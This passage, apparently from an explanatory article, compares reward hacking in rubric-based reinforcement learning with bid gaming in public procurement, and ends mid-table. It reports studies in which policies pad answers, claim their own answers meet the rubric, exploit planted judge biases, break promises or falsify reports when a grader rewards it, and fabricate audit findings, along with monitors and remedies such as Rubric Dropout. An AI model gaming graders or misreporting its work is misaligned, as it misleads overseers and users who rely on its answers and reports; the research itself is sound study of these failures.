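If the average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74 percent as likely when the rubric is hidden. A gap of zero would mean that the policy is just as likely to write those answers without the rubric.

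The answers written with the rubric in view are a good target. Before training, the policy had a reference score of 0.75 in medicine with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and its score with the rubric stayed high throughout training.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten will correlate well anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference score. The training score peaked at or just before the end of every run, so under the weak judge it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

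For policies of three sizes, stopping training when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of reference score out of 100, while stopping when the training score peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The signal worked, but a developer who ignored it in these runs would not have lost much.

The gap also cannot show that a rubric is bad. It measures how close the policy has come to answers written for the rubric, so it would look just as good even if those answers were worse for the patient.

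### Better by the rubric, worse without it

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three frontier judges chose between the two answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

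Judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a clear majority on 432 of the prompts. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, or 70 percent. The same models judged in both cases, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal.

When judging without the rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
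|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse on everything else. Conciseness dropped the most, although the loss of factual correctness is the most serious for a patient.

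GPT-5.4's overall ratings fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. But even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons without a rubric.

The weight these figures deserve depends on the judges' instructions for scoring without a rubric. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it also favours the original model's short answers, so different instructions might have given a less lopsided result.

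The result was less lopsided on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57 percent of the prompts with a clear majority both ways.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a blind audit in which people preferred the rubric-trained policy to its base model on 72 of 100 examples. That policy learned from a different judge on science questions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that rubric training can also produce long medical answers with more mistakes.

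### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues think the medical answers got worse because the rubrics rewarded adding content far more than they punished faults. They used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts:

| What the criterion checks | Share of the weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer includes something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
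| The answer avoids a fault, such as a false or invented claim | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1 percent fit neither group. Training greatly improved performance on the criteria that carried most of the weight and slightly worsened it on the rest. The invented warfarin rubric is weighted similarly, with 20 of its 25 points awarded for including something.

This tilt is understandable because a doctor can list the facts a good answer should contain, but an answer can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to list. A buyer has the same difficulty describing bad cleaning in advance.

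The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training, they found that answers meeting more of the criteria for including something were also longer and contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise. The longer answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

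A model can meet a criterion without serving its purpose, as happened with safety disclaimers. The answers went from meeting 26 percent of the safety-disclaimer criteria, by weight, to meeting 60 percent, the largest increase for any type of criterion. Yet the judges without a rubric rated the answers as slightly less safe than before. A model can earn these points by telling every patient to see a doctor, even if the rest of its advice is unsound.

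All this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't run the direct test, which would be to train a policy on rubrics with heavier penalties for faults. About 22 percent of the weight in HealthBench is on avoiding faults, which can help explain why judgments made with and without a rubric disagreed less often there. But it cannot explain why the quality of the policy's answers also fell less on HealthBench, because the policy had trained on the other rubrics.

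### Answers that praise themselves

Some policies exploit a judge more crudely, by telling it that the answer is good. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and Li's team saw models fool the judge by adding stray text and long evaluations of their own answers, so the team added criteria against such tricks.

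In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger teacher model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to score as high as possible. They then trained the small model on science questions with rubric rewards. During this second stage, it began to describe its answers as correct, complete or well organised. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 percent of the answers.

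One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and it ended with a statement that the response met the rubric criteria. It got full marks. A policy whose training had started differently wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and not to reward claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of the reward had come from the judge accepting the answers' descriptions of themselves. In 41 percent of the groups, all eight answers had received full marks, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to distinguish real answers from empty ones.

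The result depended heavily on how the policy was prepared. The other policy wrote its own answers during preparation, and a teacher that could see the rubric showed it which next words the teacher would have chosen. After the same rubric training, the search flagged only 1.7 percent of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy trained to imitate the teacher's answers may have picked up claims of compliance from them, which the reward then amplified.

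Their follow-up shows that removing the instruction to score high is not enough to prevent gaming. The teacher was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric, but the model imitating it learned to describe what an answer should contain instead of writing one. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but did neither, and got 30 points out of 30. At step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6 percent of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The drop in score is the better measure because the search also flags some legitimate advice.

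Self-praise is easier to spot than the mistakes in the medical runs because a reader can see at once that the answer is empty. It is also easier to correct, since one change to the judge's instructions removed most of the false credit.

### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a judge has, so it is hard to say when a policy found one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the weakness themselves. Their test environment, called CHERRL, adds a known bonus to the normal score:

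training score = normal rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features on each of two tasks, giving eight runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They counted exploitation as starting once the training score had diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers.

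| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Warm or polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health advice | Particular words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words, such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
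| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health advice | Fixed structure | not found | |
| Following instructions | Warm or polite closing | not found | |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases before training ended. The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers showed the feature in the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature is already more common in good answers, because training then reinforces both together. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the policy took by far the longest to find it.

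Six runs is a small sample, and the researchers' further tests weaken the evidence for the pattern. They repeated two of the runs with the bonus multiplied by 0.3 and by 1.0 instead of 0.5. Both times, the "feel free" bias had a lower odds ratio than the three-part structure, yet the policy found it about 180 to 190 steps earlier.

How often a policy already produces the feature probably matters too. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first flaw the model exploited was the one with the highest combined rate of being produced by the model and accepted by the judge.

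Once the policy had found a bias, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part structure, which was hard for the model to write. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the structure 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time.

The planted biases hurt performance on tests outside the training. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Models trained with a bias scored 44.4 when it favored particular words, 43.2 when it favored warm closings and 36.1 when it favored self-praise. Self-praise also did the most harm on a test of following instructions, where the score fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7. This bias took the longest to discover, so a short trial run would have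 missed it.

### Finding the moment from the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues knew roughly when exploitation began, so they could also test whether an AI agent can find that point from a training log. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy may be exploiting, and counts how often that feature appears at different steps to narrow down when the exploitation began.

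The best version detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 in the run with the three-part structure, where the change was gradual. General-purpose coding agents with the same log also detected exploitation in every run but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which read a few answers from each of 16 points in training and didn't compare them over time, missed three of the six, with or without access to the scores.

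The agent sometimes dated a behavior accurately but explained it incorrectly. One version dated the self-praise in health advice to within one training step but described it as a fixed format, so a developer who acted on that report would have corrected the wrong thing.

The agent was cheap to use, at about five cents per run. But all six logs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias with a large bonus, whereas the mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs came from many criteria at once and left no repeated phrase to count. Those mistakes would probably be much harder for the agent to find.

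### Larger models

Most of these experiments used policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using versions of their policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies reached higher reference scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, so increasing model size within this range did not reduce exploitation.

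This evidence covers only one family of models, one domain and the weak judge. The comparison with and without a rubric covers only the 7-billion-parameter policy. *AdvancedIF* reports tricks by Llama 4 Maverick, which is many times the size of the other models. This suggests that larger models exploit rubrics too, but the rate has not been measured.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an exploitation rate for a frontier model. A more capable policy might meet more of the criteria and rely less on the judge's mistakes. It might also be better at writing answers that get undeserved credit. Results for policies with up to 32 billion parameters fit both possibilities, since the larger policies did better work but still gained undeserved credit at about the same rate as the smaller ones.

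## How a model in training differs from a bidder

A firm can game a tender by reading the scoring rule and doing some arithmetic. The policies in these training runs gained undeserved credit without reading any rule, because training made them produce more of the answers that the judge overrated. Policies also differ from firms in their skill, their constraints, when they deliver and whom they compete with. Because of these differences, only some procurement exploits have a counterpart in training.

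### What a policy learns about the rule

In ordinary rubric training, the judge gets the rubric and the policy gets only the prompt. After the judge scores the answers, training adjusts the policy according to each answer's advantage. This process can make a habit more common even if no criterion mentions it.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, with an advantage of +1, and half are poor, with an advantage of −1. A closing offer of more help appears in 30 percent of the good answers and 20 percent of the poor ones, so in 25 percent overall. If an update makes good answers 10 percent more common and poor ones 10 percent less common, the offer will appear in 25.5 percent of answers. In general,

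change in a feature's share = size of the update × covariance of the feature with the advantage

which here is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses to track how traits spread in training. In its simulations, the reward never took the trait into account. The trait still spread when it tended to occur in good answers, and became rarer when it tended to occur in poor ones.

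In the example, the closing offer stops spreading at 30 percent because by then all the answers are good, and those with the offer no longer tend to score higher. If the judge also gives credit for the offer itself, the offer can keep spreading past that point. A flaw in the judge can therefore do more damage than a coincidence in the data.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

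A bidder studies one rule for one contract. In a road tender, one wrong quantity estimate is enough to make a skewed bid profitable. A policy may train on tens of thousands of rubrics, and a wrong weight in one of them probably does little harm because the policy rarely sees that prompt again. But faults that many rubrics share, such as giving most of the points for adding content, push the policy in the same direction each time.

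### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

Some models do reason about how their work will be scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs:

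1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style.

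If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. The researchers also kept the preference out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and choose whatever would look good.

They measured the result as a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate r are ln(r ÷ (1 − r)):

gap = log-odds of the style when the grader likes it and the other authority doesn't − log-odds when the preferences are swapped

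A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because that training had not fully worked.

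The researchers then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities. The size of the increase varied, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four tests they examined most closely.

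In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
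| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it trained on any documents. Documents stating that the grader rewards honesty made the largest difference and nearly stopped the lying. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also sided with the grader more often. In one comparison of coding styles, the average difference in rates rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

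The effect may not be general. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how a model is trained. Højmark and colleagues' study is also only indirect evidence about a judge with a medical rubric, because the grader in its coding-style documents scored code automatically.

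A reward-seeking model resembles a bidder more closely than an ordinary policy does, but it has to guess the scoring rule and can guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise that it is in a safety test but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing dangerous ones. A bidder has a published formula to work from, and would lose the bid if it misread the formula that badly.

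### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure each one. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

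For example, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind can be reinforced in about 100 of them. With 100 kinds of task, that falls to about 10. A habit that works on every kind can be reinforced in all 1,000 in both cases, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives more explicit conditions. Reward-seeking wins out as tasks become more varied if it scores better on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously, since the model assumes, among other things, that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker. A commenter objected that it also ignores how hard either approach is to learn.

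Rubric collections that mix medicine, science, writing and chat are varied in this way. If the prediction holds for them, a developer who adds subjects to make a policy more broadly useful may also make it more inclined to work out what judges like. The prediction is worth testing because developers usually add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

### How well people bid on price and quality

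Models of scoring auctions usually assume that firms find the best bid. Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding on price and quality*, tested this in a laboratory in Milan, mostly with undergraduates. Two sellers competed in each auction under the rule

score = 50 + 2 × quality − price

Each seller had a private efficiency number from 1 to 10, and supplying a given quality cost quality² ÷ (4 × efficiency) tokens. The best quality is four times the efficiency number and, as in Che's model, does not depend on the rival. A seller with an efficiency of 5 should therefore offer a quality of 20, which costs 20 tokens, and then decide only how much profit to add. An on-screen calculator showed the score, cost and earnings for any bid a student wanted to try.

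Over the students' 15 rounds, the buyer got 62.5 percent of the possible gain when sellers bid on both price and quality, and 66.5 percent when the buyer fixed the price and sellers competed only on quality. In theory, the buyer should do better when sellers bid on both. But those bids were more erratic, so the contract went more often to the seller with higher costs. This wasted 6.3 percent of the possible gain, compared with 1.6 percent in the quality-only auction.

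The gap between 62.5 and 66.5 percent is small, and Camboni and colleagues conclude only that the simpler auction did as well. Auctions on price alone did worst, as the theory predicts. Firms have more experience and more at stake than students, but the researchers point out that quality offers in Lewis and Bajari's highway tenders varied by a similarly large amount that the contracts did not explain.

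The bidders in *Scoring rules in experimental procurement* (Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, 2023) had an easier task because the experimenters assigned each of them a quality level and left them to choose only a discount. Groups of five played 11 rounds and learned the results only at the end. The bidder able to offer the highest score won 95 percent of the auctions when quality counted for two thirds of the score, but only 43 percent when the discount counted for two thirds.

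People's bids were closer to the theoretical optimum when price counted for more, so this does not show that they bid worse in that case. The paper's formulas suggest a better explanation. With a heavy weight on price, the highest score that bidders in the lower two thirds of the quality scale could reach without making a loss was always between 0.50 and 0.56, so a small misjudgement could give the contract to someone else. With a heavy weight on quality, the same bidders' highest scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.58, so the strongest bidder could make mistakes and still win.

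### Thousands of attempts instead of fifteen

Even a small training run gives a policy far more practice than a bidder gets. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project with 600 training steps, four groups per step and 16 answers per group, which makes 38,400 scored answers per run. If a trick turned up by chance in one of every 10,000 answers, such a run would produce it about four times, while a student with 15 rounds would almost certainly not find it by luck.

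But a person who understands the trick needs only one attempt. A contractor can work out from a formula that they should price cones at a dollar and concrete at four times its cost, even if nobody has ever submitted such a bid. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy has already written, so a policy can more easily find exploits that are small changes to an ordinary answer. An exploit is much harder to find this way if it requires several unusual steps together and no single step raises the reward. A reward-seeking model that reasons about its grader might think of the trick as a bidder would, then practise it.

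Training by trial and error is also less predictable than a bidder's arithmetic. Zhong trained the same starting model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and got 60 noticeably different models. The model rated its own answers without any criteria, so little steered the runs toward the same behavior. A fixed rubric would probably make the runs more alike, but two runs could still produce models that behave differently.

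### What replaces the cost of quality

A firm stops adding quality when the next unit costs more than it earns. Producing a better answer has no monetary cost for a policy, so another term has to replace c(q), the cost of supplying quality q. The closest match is the penalty for drifting from the original model.

The training objective that Zhang and colleagues start from is the average reward minus β times the drift. Under this objective, the cost of always writing a certain kind of answer is

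cost = β × ln(1 ÷ share of the original model's answers that were of this kind)

If β is 0.1 and the original model wrote such answers 1 percent of the time, the cost is 0.1 × ln(100) = 0.46, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1. A policy will not switch to them completely for an extra reward of 0.2, but it will write them more often. The same objective gives the share after training, if all other answers earn the same reward as one another:

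| Share of original answers that use a trick worth 0.2 | Share after training with β = 0.1 | Share after training with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |

With a weak penalty, even a trick that the original model almost never used can take over.

The figures assume that training runs until nothing more can improve. A real run may never produce the rarest answers, so what the policy can learn also limits the result. Behaviour that starts out common gets reinforced more often, an effect that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer". Quality is therefore harder for a policy to learn when it is unfamiliar, whereas it costs a firm more when it takes more labour or better materials.

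The analogy between a firm's costs and the drift penalty is loose. A firm's costs are real, and the buyer covers them through the price, which is why Che could show that truthful weights lead to an efficient amount of quality. Drift is not an expense that the model's users cover. The developer chooses β, the weight on the penalty, and there is no reason to think that the point where the extra reward equals the extra penalty is best for the user. The penalty also doesn't favour honesty, because it is smaller for a false answer that the reference model was likely to give than for a true answer that it was unlikely to give.

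Rubrics also usually lack anything like a price. Bidder B has to charge more if it adds certificates for its cleaners, and it loses points for the higher price. But a policy may gain points by adding another paragraph to a medical answer, and most rubrics deduct nothing for the reader's time.

### An answer is complete when the judge scores it

The city scores a cleaning plan before anyone has cleaned a classroom, but a judge scores the finished answer. A policy cannot earn points by promising to add a warning about bleeding later, and it cannot ask for more points because the question turned out to be harder than expected. Renegotiation and default therefore have no direct counterpart in training, and neither do the tools against them, such as guarantees and penalties for late work.

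Unbalanced bids also depend on a payment made after scoring, whereas a model in training receives only the score. Training still has the more basic problem of weights that don't match the value of what they reward.

A model that says its answer is complete when it isn't resembles a bidder that doesn't keep a promise. But a judge can find the gap by checking the answer, whereas a city has to wait to see whether the bidder delivers.

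The delay returns when the model does a long job and reports on it afterwards. In the promise-breaking test, o3 made its promise first and did the work later, as a contractor does. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded it by scoring each investigation separately, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that relies on such a report is scoring a description of the work, as a city does when it has only the cleaning plan.

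Some consequences of a single answer also appear late. A patient may follow bad advice that the judge gave full marks and be harmed weeks later. The judge could not observe that outcome, but the policy did not plan to deliver less than it offered.

### Answers in a group have no separate profits

Firm C was willing to lose the consulting tender because Firm A could pay it afterwards. The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy, and there is no profit to share among them.

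The advantages in a GRPO group also always sum to zero, so there is no joint gain to share. If three answers score 0.80 and a fourth is deliberately bad and scores 0, the three get an advantage of +0.58 each and the fourth gets −1.73. A cartel survives by rewarding the partner that loses on purpose, but GRPO makes the losing answer less likely in future. Cover bids and cartels therefore don't carry over, although one answer can still change another's rank by accident when criterion weights depend on the group.

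In a tender, relative scoring lets a firm's partner manipulate the scores, but a policy in training has no incentive to make one of its answers help another. This may explain why comparing answers can work better in training than procurement experience would suggest. Rosu and Wang found that their auditing model was harder to corrupt when the judge compared two investigations instead of scoring each separately.

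Different ways of answering still compete within one policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this competition that resembles those biologists use for competing populations. The equation implies that training can make a correct but less general method rarer, even though the method earns its reward without gaming the scoring. The policy then has fewer methods to fall back on, just as a buyer has fewer suppliers to turn to when small ones leave the market.

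Training several agents with separate rewards could bring back some of the missing exploits. Suppose two policies answer the same question, scoring depends on both answers, and the two share the winner's reward. A deliberately bad answer could then increase a policy's reward, because it might raise the partner's score and the loser would get a share. Without a shared reward, training would still discourage deliberately bad answers. This is an inference from the incentives, not an experimental finding.

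If a developer trained the judge and the policy together and rewarded both for high scores, the judge would have much the same incentive as an evaluator who takes bribes. In Zhong's project, the model graded its own answers, but training rewarded its rating only for being a valid number, so the grader gained nothing directly from giving a higher one. Some runs still ended with answers that praised themselves.

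### Which exploits have a counterpart

In the table, "measured" means researchers have observed the counterpart in models trained with rubrics. "Derived" means it follows from a scoring or training formula, but researchers haven't measured how often it happens. "Absent" means there is neither kind of evidence, in some cases because training lacks something the exploit needs.

| Exploit in a tender | Counterpart in rubric training | Evidence |
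|---|---|---|
| Adding quality that earns more points than it is worth | Long answers that meet more criteria but serve the reader worse | Measured, although the link to the rubric's weights is only a correlation |
| Writing a plan that honest markers overrate | Answers that the judge passes by mistake | Measured, as exploitation rates |
| Making promises without keeping them | Answers that claim to be complete or to meet the rubric | Measured |
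| Bidding so low that price outweighs poor quality | Useful content that outweighs dangerous advice | Derived |
| Bidding exactly at a cap or step | Answers that do the minimum needed to pass each criterion | Derived |
| Changing the winner with a losing bid | Answers that change the weights of criteria for the rest of the group | Derived, for methods such as GDPO, and without intent |
| Skewing unit prices towards underestimated items | None, because there is no later payment | Absent |
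| Bidding low and renegotiating | None for single answers, possible for long jobs that end in a report | Absent |
| Submitting cover bids or forming a cartel | None within one policy, possible for agents that share a reward | Absent |
| Bribing the evaluator | A judge that gains from the policy's high scores | Absent |
| Writing criteria for one firm | Rubrics that favour the style of the model whose answers they were based on | Absent |

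## Which procurement remedies work for rubric rewards

Public buyers try to stop gaming by making scores harder to predict, revising their rules, setting minimum standards and checking bids more carefully. Developers can do all of this with a rubric, often more easily than buyers can, because a model in training has no legal right to a stable scoring rule. But some procurement remedies work by making firms distrust their partners or worry about their next contract, and these don't carry over because a model in training has neither concern.

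Absolute scoring carries over directly to rubric rewards, but the other remedies need more thought. In training, absolute scoring means fixing the criterion weights, which stops one answer from changing how two others rank.

### Marks that a cartel cannot predict

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation awards about 15,000 construction contracts a year. Before 2005, nearly all of them went to the lowest bidder. The ministry then gradually switched to scoring bids by technical points divided by price. The ministry announces how many points each aspect of a plan can earn, but engineers decide the marks, and a firm cannot be sure how many points its plan will get.

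Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* that winning bids were lower in scoring auctions than in price-only auctions, by about 2 percent of the reserve price, after controlling for the firm, the type of work and the month. This is surprising because better work costs more, so scoring quality should raise prices. Their explanation is that scoring makes collusion harder. Suppose a cartel has chosen firm A to win, and the other firms have agreed to submit weak plans. Firm B can secretly write a better plan and take the contract. The ministry publishes the marks but not the plans, so the others cannot tell whether B cheated or got a generous marker. They have to either punish firms that were only lucky or let some cheating pass, and both make it harder to keep prices high.

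The pattern of winners supports this. In contracts that came up every year, the previous winner usually won the close contests under the old rule. Under the new rule, it still tended to offer the lowest price but did no better than its rivals when the scores were close. Winning bids also fell more where the marks were noisier, by a further 3.6 percent of the reserve price when the standard deviation of the marks rose from 3 to 9 points. But scoring seems to have raised winning bids among the firms that had bid lowest before the reform, and so were probably competing.

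Ortner and colleagues show in their model that only a moderate amount of noise gives B a reason to cheat on the cartel. If marks are almost random, a better plan hardly improves B's chances. They also warn that subjective marks could backfire where officials are corrupt. The ministry kept its markers' identities secret during their terms.

A single policy has no partners to distrust, so a noisy judge would only make its training less efficient.

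### Drawing the rule by lot

In Italy, groups of firms had learned to move the cut-off for abnormally low bids. From 2016, buyers that awarded smaller contracts on price therefore drew the formula for the cut-off by lot during the tender. The law listed five methods, one with four variants, so any set of bids had eight possible cut-offs. The buyer could then automatically exclude every bid at or beyond the resulting cut-off.

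Grosso, Prizzon and Rebaudengo (2019), in *The anti-disturbance system in public tenders*, calculated how each possible draw would have affected two real tenders in Piedmont. In a small services contract with 17 bids, the same firm would have won in six of the eight cases. In a €1.8 million works contract with 171 bids, the draws would have produced seven different winners. Depending on the draw, the buyer would have excluded between 9 and 95 bids, and the winning discount would have ranged from 25.99 to 29.70 percent, a difference of about €67,000. This randomness would have made it hard for a firm to manipulate the result, but also hard for an honest firm to win on merit. Grosso and colleagues object that the system prioritizes unpredictability over its real purpose, which is to identify prices too low to be credible.

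The 2023 procurement code still allows the lottery. A buyer can either name the method in advance or draw it when evaluating the bids, according to *Appalti, Metodo C* (2024), a note by the Italian builders' association ANCE. One method combines a published reference discount with a random element that depends on the bids received.

Firms can adapt to a lottery if they bid under it often enough. In 2006 the Valle d'Aosta region added a random number to its average-bid rule, which lowered the winning discount by an unpredictable amount. Galavotti, Moretti and Valbonesi (2018), in *Sophisticated Bidders in Beauty-Contest Auctions*, found that firms responded by shifting most discounts from near the top of each auction's range to below the middle. Firms also got better at the new format with practice, while skill in the old one did not help them significantly. In an earlier version of the study,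 Galavotti, Moretti and Valbonesi (2014) estimated from 1,501 lottery bids that a firm with twice the accumulated record of good bids came about 23 percent closer to the best bid.

These firms could not predict any single draw, but they could learn which bids were profitable on average. A policy learns the same way, so randomness alone is unlikely to remove a trick that earns points on average, though it might slow the policy in learning it.

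### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues proposed a random scoring rule for training in August 2026. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out some of the criteria at each step:

1. For each prompt, randomly drop a fraction f of the criteria, but keep at least three.
2. Score every answer in the group on the criteria that remain.
3. Divide by the total weight of those criteria, and compute the advantages as usual.
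4. Draw a new selection at the next training step.

Suppose the draw removes the bleeding warning from the warfarin rubric, leaving weights that add up to 15. The answer with only the referral now scores 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73, the same as the answer that also includes the warning. At this step, the policy gets no extra reward for including the warning.

All the answers in a group need the same selection of criteria, called a mask. If each answer had its own mask, one could rank first because its mask had removed the criteria it failed. Sharing the mask also makes the division in step 3 harmless, because it scales every reward in the group by the same factor, which cancels out of the advantage.

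The argument for dropout concerns the noise it adds. Let d be an answer's mark on a criterion, 1 or 0, minus the group's average mark on it. The answer's lead over the group, in points, is

u = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

If each criterion has an independent chance f of being dropped, then

average of u under dropout = (1 − f) × u with the full rubric

variance of u under dropout = f × (1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + … + wₙ²dₙ²)

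Suppose two answers are both 10 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other by one point on each of ten criteria. With f at 0.5, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer leads by 10 points half the time and by nothing the other half, so its lead has a standard deviation of 5, compared with only 1.6 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so a trick aimed at one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement.

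Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established mechanism, partly because GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that changes with the mask. The formula does not distinguish between an answer that leads on one heavily weighted criterion because of a trick and one that leads because of a warning that could save the patient's life. The average lead also shrinks in the same proportion for every answer, so whatever earned a higher reward under the full rubric still does on average.

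### What dropout did to the scores

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate test questions with their own rubrics. The medical test was the hard part of HealthBench, and the science test came from a benchmark called ResearchQA. These are the average reference scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

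| Test and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
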